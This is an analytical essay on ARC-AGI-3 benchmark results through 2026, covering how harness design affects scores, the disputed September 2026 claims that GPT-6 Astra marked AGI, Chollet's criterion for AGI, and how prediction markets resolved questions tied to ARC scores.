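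Entrants in the 2026 competition's ARC-AGI-3 track had to work under tighter limits. Their systems ran offline on models with freely downloadable weights and played the private games. At the end of June, the research group Tufa Labs led with an entry called The Duck, which scored 1.21%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The harness turns the game state into Python variables and also shows the model an image of the board.
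2. The model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, reasons and writes code to examine the board.
3. It makes a move, sees the result and repeats the process.
4. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages and keeps the recent ones.

Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. Other entrants had similar trouble adding to The Duck. Lencevicius cites one who tried extra features one at a time and found that almost none raised the score. The entrant who placed third in June reported that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores, which is another reason to be careful with NVIDIA's 100%.

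In December, Tufa Labs won the track with 72.56%, about 60 times its June score. No one won the $700,000 Grand Prize. The winning score was slightly higher than GPT-6.2's in the Standard harness, although the games differed and Tufa Labs had built its system for this test.

### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide only what to write down. By ARC Prize's definition, AGI can acquire any skill a person can, and people cope with unfamiliar working conditions without an engineer adapting the conditions to them. A shared interface also allows comparisons between companies, whereas the Provider Adapter depends on private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read and that each company handles differently.

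But the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next, while the Standard harness erases a model's reasoning after each move and leaves it a transcript of the last 40 screens. ARC Prize regards a code interpreter as an advantage over people because the testers didn't have one. By that logic, removing a model's reasoning is a handicap. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and sells them that way. The Standard harness therefore tests them under conditions their users seldom encounter.

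ARC Prize's reply, that a capable system should notice it keeps losing its thoughts and take better notes, is reasonable. Since the spring, the prompt has asked the model to include any context it wants to carry forward, a change linked from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Lencevicius quotes the sentence, which contains no warning that everything else will disappear. Some models manage anyway. Good note-taking is a real ability, but it is different from learning a new game, and the human baseline did not depend on it.

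The adapter score is better evidence on whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because it comes closer to the conditions in which people played. The Standard score is the relevant one for the claim that a model needs no special arrangements, and the best model still loses nearly a fifth of the available credit on it. A score from a harness built for these games reflects the engineers' work as well as the model's ability.

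ARC Prize could narrow the disagreement by having the Standard harness summarize old turns the same way for every model. In Lencevicius's small experiment, that one change raised the average score from 9% to 63% without using any company's private reasoning format.

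## The September 2026 claim that AGI had arrived, and why ARC-AGI's creator does not accept a pass as proof

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published the model's near-perfect score on the hidden games. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios quoted his closing line in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

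ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Constantin reports that Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### What Brockman's claim rested on

Brockman's wording was looser than the headlines. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) treats this as a historical claim. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, but it still began the smartphone era. Bauschard, who writes about education, points out that Brockman never said OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. That reading is fair, but it makes the claim very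 hard to check, because only later events can show when an era began.

Accounts of the launch don't support Constantin's statement that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Axios story doesn't mention ARC-AGI. It describes a model that works inside other people's software, formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return from a wage form. According to Information Age, Brockman thought Astra's control of a user's computer was particularly important because it handles spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than any person could. OpenAI's announcement listed computer use and browsing first among Astra's strengths, and gave the ARC-AGI-3 score after its 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

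ARC-AGI-3 still mattered to the claim. Brockman posted "arc-agi-3 is now saturated" on launch day, and OpenAI's announcement said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. Most of the other results showed skill in one field, such as mathematics or hacking. Only the ARC-AGI-3 result compared Astra with ordinary people learning something new, so it supplied most of the evidence for the word "general". OpenAI also took care over which score it reported. The draft it sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's adapter run at maximum effort, but the published announcement gave the higher score from a run at lower effort.

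OpenAI's charter makes paid work the test of AGI, but the evidence on it was weaker than the emphasis on computer use suggests. EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on a version of GDPval using Elo, the chess rating system. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 80 points lower there than an older model. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time.

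Broader measures gave conflicting results. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, ranked Astra first among the models it tracks. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 but hardly at all on the Artificial Analysis index, which weakens the case for treating ARC-AGI-3's games as a measure of general ability.

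Before Brockman's remarks, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had played down the label on the Sources podcast. He called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here or at least close, and saw no significance in declaring it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it had plenty of meaning for OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

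Huang's agreement adds little evidence. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that he had already said AGI was here, at a time when no leading model scored above 1% on the games. Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang's September post contained "no evidence and no definitions" and amounted to deciding a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

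### The case that Astra's result shows AGI

A better argument than Brockman's or Huang's starts from ARC Prize's own method. Greg Kamradt said in a 2025 talk, summarized by AI Engineer (2025), that people are the only proven example of general intelligence. ARC Prize therefore looks for problems that people can solve and AI cannot, and these problems define the gap between them. By March 2026 ARC Prize thought the largest remaining gap was learning to act in unfamiliar surroundings. According to TBPN's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a digest of a technology talk show, Knoop argued at the launch that earlier AI victories at Go and the video game Dota had depended on strategies and scaffolding that researchers built by hand, help that the new games would remove.

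Astra then finished nearly all of the hidden games, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the typical person who succeeded. ARC Prize's definition of AGI depends on learning skills as efficiently as people do, and Astra learned these unfamiliar games more efficiently than the people ARC Prize had tested. Anyone who says a gap remains between the model and people ought to be able to name a task that shows it.

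Astra's lower score, 62.7% in the Standard harness, doesn't support the sceptics either. The published records imply that an average tester could score at most about 64% on the public games, and Astra came close to that even though it lost its private reasoning after every move.

This argument establishes parity only at learning small games. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026) made the same point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he was unusually generous to an OpenAI model. He had campaigned for almost a decade for systems that build explicit symbolic models of the world, and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra does so. But he suspected that it would do best where answers can be verified and would run into many problems on open-ended tasks.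 He thought the key unknown was how robust the ability is. Artificial Analysis's flat index gives his suspicion some support, though an average over many kinds of test is a poor way to detect a new ability.

The research firm Forrester went further than ARC Prize and declared that AGI was here, if only just. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* relies on criteria that the firm published in August 2025, and Forrester deserves credit for setting them out before making the claim. They describe software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester cites the Python libraries that Astra wrote during the games. However, Forrester mentions the libraries together with the 62.7% score, although Astra wrote them in a separate run with the *PRO-LONG* harness, where it could execute code.

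Forrester also concedes that Astra loses whatever it learns when the session ends, and that collaboration is its weakest ability. A system at Forrester's first stage of AGI must carry out connected tasks over several days, identify gaps in its own knowledge, and use memory and self-criticism to improve its actions. But it need only be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, so this stage requires little generality.

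### Chollet's criterion

Chollet has said that passing ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. On this view, a system that fails is not AGI, and one that passes might not be either. ARC Prize agrees, and is fairly strict about the requirement, since it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. None of the leading models had done that by December.

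The Hacker News commenter intenex was ready to call Astra AGI and asked people who resist the label what a system would still have to do. Chollet had answered this in his December 2024 article on o3, where he wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

This criterion has an advantage over any fixed test, because developers can prepare for a known kind of task but not specifically for whatever somebody thinks of next. Under this criterion, a high score can't prove that AGI has arrived, because an AI that has passed a thousand tasks may still fail another. One task that a child finds easy and the best AI can't do is enough to show that AGI has not arrived.

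Walsh made a prediction based on the same criterion. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he gave no example.

The criterion's most serious problem is that it depends on how hard people look for a suitable task. If a small foundation fails to find one in a year, either no such task exists or the foundation wasn't imaginative enough, and the criterion includes no rule for when to stop looking. ARC Prize also has a stake in the outcome, because it exists to publish such tasks.

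"Easy for ordinary humans" also needs a numerical threshold. ARC Prize accepted a game if two of about ten testers finished it, and testers completed only 42% of their attempts at the public games. Tasks that most people fail are not easy in the everyday sense, and a system could fail them while being as capable as most people. If nine in ten people had to succeed, a gap between humans and AI would be harder to find, and AGI would arrive sooner by this criterion.

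Taken literally, the criterion also covers tying shoelaces, so no system without a body could qualify. It is also narrower than ARC Prize's definition because it covers only easy tasks. The definition requires a system to learn difficult trades, such as surgery or violin making, as efficiently as a person does. A system might handle every easy task anyone could invent and still be unable to do that. Running out of easy tasks would therefore be strong evidence for AGI as ARC Prize defines it, but not quite the same thing.

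### Whether a single test could settle the question

Walsh says ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it. He seems right that no single test can prove a system is AGI. But a single test can still provide evidence against that claim, which is how Chollet uses low scores, and Walsh's argument doesn't rule out using a broad set of tests.

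Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, makes the more basic objection that AGI lacks the stable definition needed to measure it. "AGI has a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem," she told Information Age. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, but what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase leaves out things such as care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also spoken of systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools or memory.

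Her last question applies to Astra, whose score depends on how much of its own reasoning the software lets it keep. Johnson concludes that a high score can show that a system performs well on a benchmark, but not that it has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

Johnson says she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is no definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either, so strictly her reason supports withholding judgement. ARC Prize avoids this difficulty by committing itself to a definition, which may be the wrong one but makes clear what evidence would count. A sensible way to take Johnson's point is to ask whether a system meets a stated definition, and how strongly a given test bears on that, rather than simply whether it is AGI.

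### How much a pass or a failure should change someone's mind

Evidence that doesn't prove a claim can still make it more likely, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount. The rule is simplest with odds. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9. After a pass, the odds become:

```
new odds = old odds × (chance that an AGI would pass)
                      / (chance that a system that isn't AGI would pass)
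```

How much a pass on ARC-AGI raises the probability that a system is AGI depends on how likely a system short of AGI would be to pass. Suppose that an AGI would certainly pass, and that the probability before the test was 10%. If a system short of AGI would pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.2, or 5. The odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, and the probability rises to about 36%. If a system short of AGI would pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the probability rises to about 12%.

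For a failure, the calculation uses the chances of failing. Every row of the next table starts from a 10% probability. The numbers are made up to show how the rule works.

| Chance that an AGI would pass | Chance that a system short of AGI would pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| 100% | 80% | 12% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
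| 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |

A single failure proves that a system is not an AGI only if an AGI would be certain to pass. If an AGI would fail half the time, because the software confuses it or the pass mark is too high, a failure lowers the probability that the system is an AGI only from 10% to 6.5%.

Both causes are realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the games puzzled OpenAI because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Changing two settings then tripled its score on the public games. GPT-5.6 was probably not AGI, but its 7.8% was weaker evidence of that than it looked. Average people score 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system with exactly their abilities would miss the 85% pass mark that ARC Prize once set for its Grand Prize.

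A very low score avoids the second problem. Bouchard treated o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. "Conclusive" is slightly too strong, because language models had trouble reading large grids. But the inference was good, since ordinary people average 60% and anything that learns as well as they do should score far above 3%.

The chance that a system short of AGI would pass is hard to estimate, but it has turned out to be high for the grid puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry scored over 91% on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody thinks a program built for one kind of puzzle is AGI. Someone who would have put that chance at 20% in 2024 should now put it much higher and give less weight to passes on the two grid-puzzle tests. The games are a better test in this respect because practice on similar games should help less, but an offline entry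 from Tufa Labs still reached 72.56% on the private games by December.

Multiplying the odds by five for each version of the test would also be a mistake. Three passes would raise the odds from 1:9 to 125:9, a probability of 93%, but only if each pass were separate evidence. The passes share possible causes that have nothing to do with AGI, such as companies spending heavily on training for tasks that a computer can check. Someone who already believes that this training explains the first two passes should expect it to explain part of the third. For the same reason, the scores above 97% that Google and Anthropic models reached in October and November add little to Astra's. If those models are not AGI, then a system short of AGI can pass.

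### Chollet's forecasts

In August 2025 Chollet put AGI about five years away, or around 2030. In March 2026 he expected it in the early 2030s, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. The numbering fits ARC Prize's plans. Knoop said that month that it intended to release a new version every year at least through the fifth, and at that pace the sixth would come out in 2029 and the seventh in 2030.

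He had also forecast that AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", or sooner if the large companies targeted it, in posts from February 2026 that users quoted in the Hacker News discussion with intenex. Saturation took a little over five months from the release of the games. After Astra's result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine, which relays a report by The Decoder. "Twice as fast" fits the five-month interval, but Pixel Magazine gives no new date for AGI. Halving the time left until his earlier forecast of the early 2030s would give about 2029. That is only a rough guide to what he may have meant, since progress on one benchmark doesn't determine the pace of everything else AGI would need.

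Another of his predictions had a mixed outcome. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued in a 2025 talk that scaling up models alone had run its course and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions much as programmers do. Astra fits that description rather well, since it used shorthand rules for each game and wrote programs when it had the tools. His claim about scaling looks doubtful, because Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods.

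### The charge of moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses "the independent parties" of raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence every time a system gets close. It aims this mainly at Marcus, who helped write one definition of AGI and then cited a list of ten requirements from a bet. But people have made a similar complaint about Chollet since o3, and in March 2026 a forum user predicted that he would dismiss a high score on ARC-AGI-3 as gaming and release a fourth version. Comparing what Chollet said before each result with what he said after it is the way to judge the charge.

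| Version | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024: solving it from core knowledge would be a huge milestone, but not necessarily AGI | December 2024: o3 is a breakthrough, but not AGI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2024, on the first version: a high score should come without training that anticipates the hidden tasks | March 2026: companies tried to guess the tasks in advance |
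| ARC-AGI-3 | February and March 2026: saturation in about a year, and AGI around the sixth or seventh version | September 2026: progress is faster than expected, and AGI will come sooner |

ARC-AGI's creator has been consistent on the main point. Half a year before Astra, he said he expected AGI to arrive with the sixth or seventh version, so he cannot regard passing the third as AGI. ARC Prize also points out that when it launched the games, it said saturating them would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It was planning successors well before anyone passed. OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) appeared in April, when the top score was still below 1%. The forum user was right about the fourth version but wrong about the reaction, since ARC Prize celebrated Astra's result.

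In the technical report, Chollet (2026) presents the games as a way of studying "agentic intelligence", which is much narrower than AGI. But ARC Prize had advertised the puzzles since 2024 as a formal benchmark of AGI, and ARC Prize (2026) announced the new games along with a contest whose goal was to "close the gap between human and artificial intelligence". Semafor, citing the foundation, reported that the games would warn when true AGI arrives. Readers who followed only the headlines had good reason to think that a pass would mean AGI, and to feel misled in September.

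Chollet also lowered his assessment of ARC-AGI-1 after o3 beat it. In a January 2025 post that Willison (2025) collected, he called it the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, so a pass shows only that a system has some. This is hard to reconcile with the advertising, though it agrees with what he had told Patel.

A fairer version of the complaint concerns low scores. The Decoder reported that when the games came out, their creators said results below 1% showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. Anyone who read the low scores that way has to treat scores near 100% as a sign that AGI is closer, and Chollet did so when he brought his forecast forward.

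### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In September, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

The organizers reason that AI has become extremely good at problems that somebody has already stated precisely. Their December review described 2026 as the year in which leading models showed they could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalized them. Among its examples was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The organizers think this work draws on the same abilities as the games: acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring.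 Progress on open problems has been quick. When Astra launched, it had solved two of the 68 in a new FrontierMath set, and no other model had solved any. Its attempts cost up to $300 each, and more than $220,000 was spent on additional runs.

"Invention gap" may be the wrong name for what is left. Proving the Riemann hypothesis took ideas that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859, so a model that contributes to such a proof is inventive in some sense. It may lack the ability to decide which problem is worth posing, and to recognize a good answer when nobody has said what one would look like.

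Invention is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's criterion, which requires tasks that ordinary people find easy. Few people ever prove a theorem or design a machine, but children make up games with whatever is lying around, and other children can quickly tell whether a game is good. A test could give people and models the same few pieces and ask each to invent a game that strangers can learn and want to play again. If ordinary people did this much better than the models, that would be the kind of gap the criterion describes. If ARC-AGI-4 instead contains tasks that only unusually creative people can do, a low score would be weak evidence that AI has not reached the level of an ordinary person, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

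Scoring would be difficult as well. Every version so far has had an answer or a winning state that a computer can check, which also lets companies generate and grade millions of practice tasks. Companies could prepare in the same way for a test of invention with an automatic checker. Without an automatic checker, ARC Prize would need human judges, who are slow, cost money and disagree about what is new.

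## Using ARC-AGI scores to settle forecasts and bets

People can't score a forecast about AGI unless they agree on what would count as AGI, and they don't. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believed that AGI had arrived, while ARC Prize thought the evidence was lacking, so a bet on "AGI in 2026" would have had two defensible outcomes. Asking whether a company will announce AGI shifts the dispute to what counts as an announcement. In October 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 6% chance that a major lab would "officially declare AGI" by the end of the year. If the question had run a year later, someone would have had to decide whether Brockman's personal belief was an official declaration.

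An ARC-AGI score is easier to check than a claim of AGI. ARC Prize measures it on hidden tasks, so neither the AI company nor the people betting decide the result. Forecasters have used the score as a stand-in for AGI. The description of Manifold's question *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* connects the prize with "substantial progress towards AGI".

Manifold users trade in play money called mana (Ṁ), and the price serves as a probability. The person who wrote the question normally decides the outcome. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect probabilities from forecasters and score them once the outcome is known.

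### Four dates for "85% on ARC"

Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* names the benchmark in its title but no version, task set or budget. In January 2025 its 11 forecasters had a median date of July 2025, although o3 had scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks and 91.5% on the public ones in December 2024. Either they were assuming narrower terms than the title's, or they had not updated their forecasts. Depending on the terms, the answer moves by two years:

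| Reading of "85% on ARC" | Reached by | System |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, any cost | December 2024 | o3 with 1,024 samples |
| ARC-AGI-1, for less than $10,000 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| ARC-AGI-2, commercial models | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, offline contest | December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's entry and three others |

Ryan Greenblatt, who had reached 50% with GPT-4o by sampling thousands of programs per puzzle, wrote more specific criteria for Manifold's 2024 market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. Traders could bet on deadlines at the start of 2025, 2026, 2028 or 2030. He allowed any commercial model, limited spending to roughly $10,000, and excluded systems whose semi-private scores suggested heavy overfitting. He admitted that he didn't know how the limit should apply to a private model without a public price, and within months OpenAI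 announced such a model, o3.

With six samples per puzzle, o3 solved 331 of the 400 public tasks (82.8%), nine short of the target. With 1,024 samples it easily passed the target but cost far more than the limit, so the option for the start of 2025 resolved NO. One trader who had bought too quickly complained of "mana punishment" for not reading the fine print.

o3 might have reached 85% with far fewer than 1,024 samples per puzzle. If each doubling from 6 samples had added the same number of solved puzzles, it would have needed about 23 samples per puzzle, at a cost of around $25,000.

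The price changes Greenblatt worried about could also have determined how the market resolved, because the criteria did not specify the date on which to read the cost. ARC Prize first put the six-sample public run at $6,677 and later listed it at $66,772. If o3 had solved nine more puzzles, the market would have resolved YES at the first price and NO at the second.

The terms for the next option, 1 January 2026, appear to have been met. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the semi-private tasks in December 2025 at $11.64 per task. At that rate, a run on 500 tasks would cost about $5,800, and the public tasks are easier. Traders had put that option at 82% in October.

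### Betting on the Grand Prize

ARC Prize moved its contest to ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, which complicated the use of its Grand Prize as a criterion. The prize had looked even simpler to use, since an organization either pays a prize or doesn't. Questions already written about the prize had different provisions for changes.

Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* set the bar at 85% on the private set of Chollet's corpus, even if the organizers changed their requirements. This rule covered a new threshold but not a new corpus, and the contest later switched to one. The title later gained "(v1, 2024 dataset)", which made the meaning clear but tied the market to a test that the contest no longer used. One trader called the contest's switch "really unfair" to people who had put work into solutions, unless ARC Prize had warned them.

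Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* and its successor, *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, are tied to the prize instead. Their primary rule requires 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If ARC Prize changes the test or the threshold, the markets resolve based on whether whichever prize is labeled "ARC Grand Prize" is paid.

| Grand Prize claimed | February 2025 | June 2025 |
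|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 (ARC-AGI-1) | 57% | 20% |
| Before January 2026 | 53% | 12% |
| Before January 2027 | 78% | 33% |

The June figures are from Manifold. AI systems did not get worse at puzzles that spring, so most of the drop probably came from the new test. If so, the 78% was a forecast of ARC Prize's plans as well as of AI progress.

No one won the Grand Prize in the 2025 contest, and ARC Prize then changed the rules twice more. In March 2026 it announced that, because this was the contest's last year on ARC-AGI-2, the Grand Prize would go to the top score, with a separate bonus for reaching 85%. By June the rules instead gave the Grand Prize to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. Under either version, ARC Prize was almost certain to give an award called the Grand Prize, although it reserves the right to make fewer awards.

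That put the two clauses of the 2027 market in conflict. YES was almost certain if the label was enough, but unlikely if the winner needed 85%. In the spring, one trader estimated the chance of YES at 12% because the best contest entry had scored 24%. The trader did not mention the guaranteed prize. In June the market price was 45%. Someone who gave YES a 12% chance if 85% was required, and a 100% chance if the label was enough, would reach 45% by putting the chance that the label was enough at about three in eight.

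Since 4 December 2026, both clauses of the 2027 market have led to YES, because Chen's entry passed 85% and, as EconoTimes reports, also won the Grand Prize. Faisal's total of roughly $450,000 for Chen is consistent with a Grand Prize win, since first place and an equal share of the 85% bonus come to only $112,500. The win also settles Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, where the correct bracket, 2025–2026, had stood at 40%. If the best entry had scored 60%, ARC Prize would still have owed somebody a Grand Prize, and the author of the 2027 market would have had to choose between conflicting clauses.

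### The contest and the leaderboard in 2025

ARC Prize publishes contest scores for small offline systems and leaderboard scores for commercial models, and a question about "the top score" can refer to either. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* used the contest score and resolved NO on 5 December 2025, because the winning team, NVARC, had scored 24%. The same question about the leaderboard would have resolved YES, since Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 Pro both reached 54% that month. One trader had lost money on a linked market that rose above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, and another asked what commercial models had to do with the question.

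Good Judgment Open ran two questions on the same contest from July to November 2025. In one, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), 17 forecasters gave a 54% probability to the correct bracket, which ran from 20% to just under 30%. The brackets in that question had clear endpoints. Those in Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* overlapped, so it needed an extra rule that put a score of exactly 30% in the higher bracket.

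Forecasters did worse on Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025). They gave 73% to six big developers, with OpenAI first at 29%, and 28% to "Another organization", which was correct. The contest excluded models that run on a company's own servers, so most of the six developers' best-known systems could not enter. An entrant could have built on one of their downloadable models, but the criteria did not make clear whether the result would count as the developer's model or the entrant's.

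Another difference was that a winning score from a team that refused to publish would count in the question about organizations but not in the accuracy question. MindsAI, the top team of 2024, had refused to publish. If the 2025 winner had done the same, the two questions could have been resolved using different teams' scores.

### The ARC-AGI-3 markets

The interactive games brought new complications because their scores depend on a formula and on the harness. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied solely on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard for its resolution. Three weeks after the test came out, ARC Prize changed the human baseline and the cap on each level, which raised scores by about half a point. The market's creator was "pretty annoyed" because people had traded on the original meaning, but had to accept the new rules because applying the old ones required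 data from hidden games that ARC Prize does not publish.

The April change did not affect the outcome. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in both of ARC Prize's harnesses on 3 September, so on any reading the threshold was reached between July 2026 and January 2027. Traders had given a 52% chance that this would happen before January. But half a point can matter when a score is close to the threshold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness in October, so the April change could have decided a market on whether Google would reach 50%.

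The Manifold market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* led to an argument about whether results from harnesses should count. In April the market's creator pointed to a result of about 80% on the public games, from a fairly simple harness around Claude Opus 4.6. The creator feared that accepting such results would turn the question into which lab first submitted "a benchmark-specific harness", and leaned towards counting only fairly plain language models. One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively, and another wanted to rely entirely on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

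Relying on the leaderboard was the most workable approach because it leaves the hard judgement to ARC Prize, which has to make it anyway. But it would not have settled every version of the question once ARC Prize began reporting results from two official harnesses. For a 50% threshold, the answer is OpenAI in both. For a 75% threshold, it would be OpenAI with the Provider Adapter, in September, but Anthropic with the Standard harness, where only Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 75% by December.

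The harness matters most in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which resolves YES if a model matches or beats the human baseline in ARC Prize's own evaluation. Traders disagreed about the baseline. Some wanted to use the average person's score, while others pointed out that the technical report defines the baseline as 100%, which under the original rules meant matching the second-best player on every level. One trader finished a game in 469 moves, fewer than the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because doing well on some levels could not make up for doing worse on others.

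After the April change, another trader believed an AI could score up to 115%. That limit applies to single levels, while the score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%, so a model needs a perfect total to meet the baseline. In May the market price was 16%, and one trader had put the chance below 1%.

| Result in 2026 | Score | At or above 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, September | 99.9% | Only if rounded |
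| GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter, November | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness, November | 81.2% | No |

This market should resolve YES by its wording. The criteria do not mention a harness, and the benchmark's creators evaluated GPT-6.2 in both harnesses. ARC Prize had already written in September that Astra surpassed human parity by its measure of action efficiency. People who bet on NO have reason to object, though, because ARC Prize's official test in the spring allowed no such help with memory, and at least one trader mentioned that rule when discussing how hard the target was.

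### Metaculus's questions about AGI

Metaculus also has questions about AGI itself, and their criteria do not include ARC. In the best-known one, the first "weakly general" AI is a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to;
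- reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A stricter question adds, among other things, a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and the assembly of a model car by a robot.

Metaculus's mixed list of tests is harder to pass by practising one kind of task, and the stricter of its two questions covers physical work, which ARC-AGI leaves out. But no single body administers the tests. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, so someone has to judge which systems would have won it. Only a developer could know how many SAT papers were in a model's training data, and even the developer may not know if the model was trained on much of the web. No one has to run the Atari test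 on a new model either. The Metaculus questions therefore cover a broader idea of AGI, but ARC Prize provides a more reliable measurement. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI does not resolve either Metaculus question.

### What to fix in advance

Most of the disputes came from terms that the question's author could have written down beforehand. It helps to name the leaderboard as the source that settles the question, but the leaderboard has its own rules. In June 2026 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run cost more than that, so a strict reader could have argued that Astra didn't belong on the leaderboard, although ARC Prize said it would report both of Astra's results there.

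Published figures can also change, so a forecasting question needs to specify the date on which the score will be read. Constantin reports that five metrics changed after Astra's launch.

Rules about training are the hardest to write. Greenblatt's exclusion of overfitted systems is sensible, but it would not cover training on puzzles similar to ARC's, and nobody outside the company that built the system could enforce a ban on that. It is better to allow any training and exclude only the scores that ARC Prize withdraws.

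Here is a question that fixes these terms: *Will an AI model score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness before 1 July 2027?*

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Version and scoring | ARC-AGI-3 under the scoring rules of 1 January 2027. If ARC Prize changes them and publishes no scores under the old ones, the question is void. |
| Task set | All 55 semi-private games |
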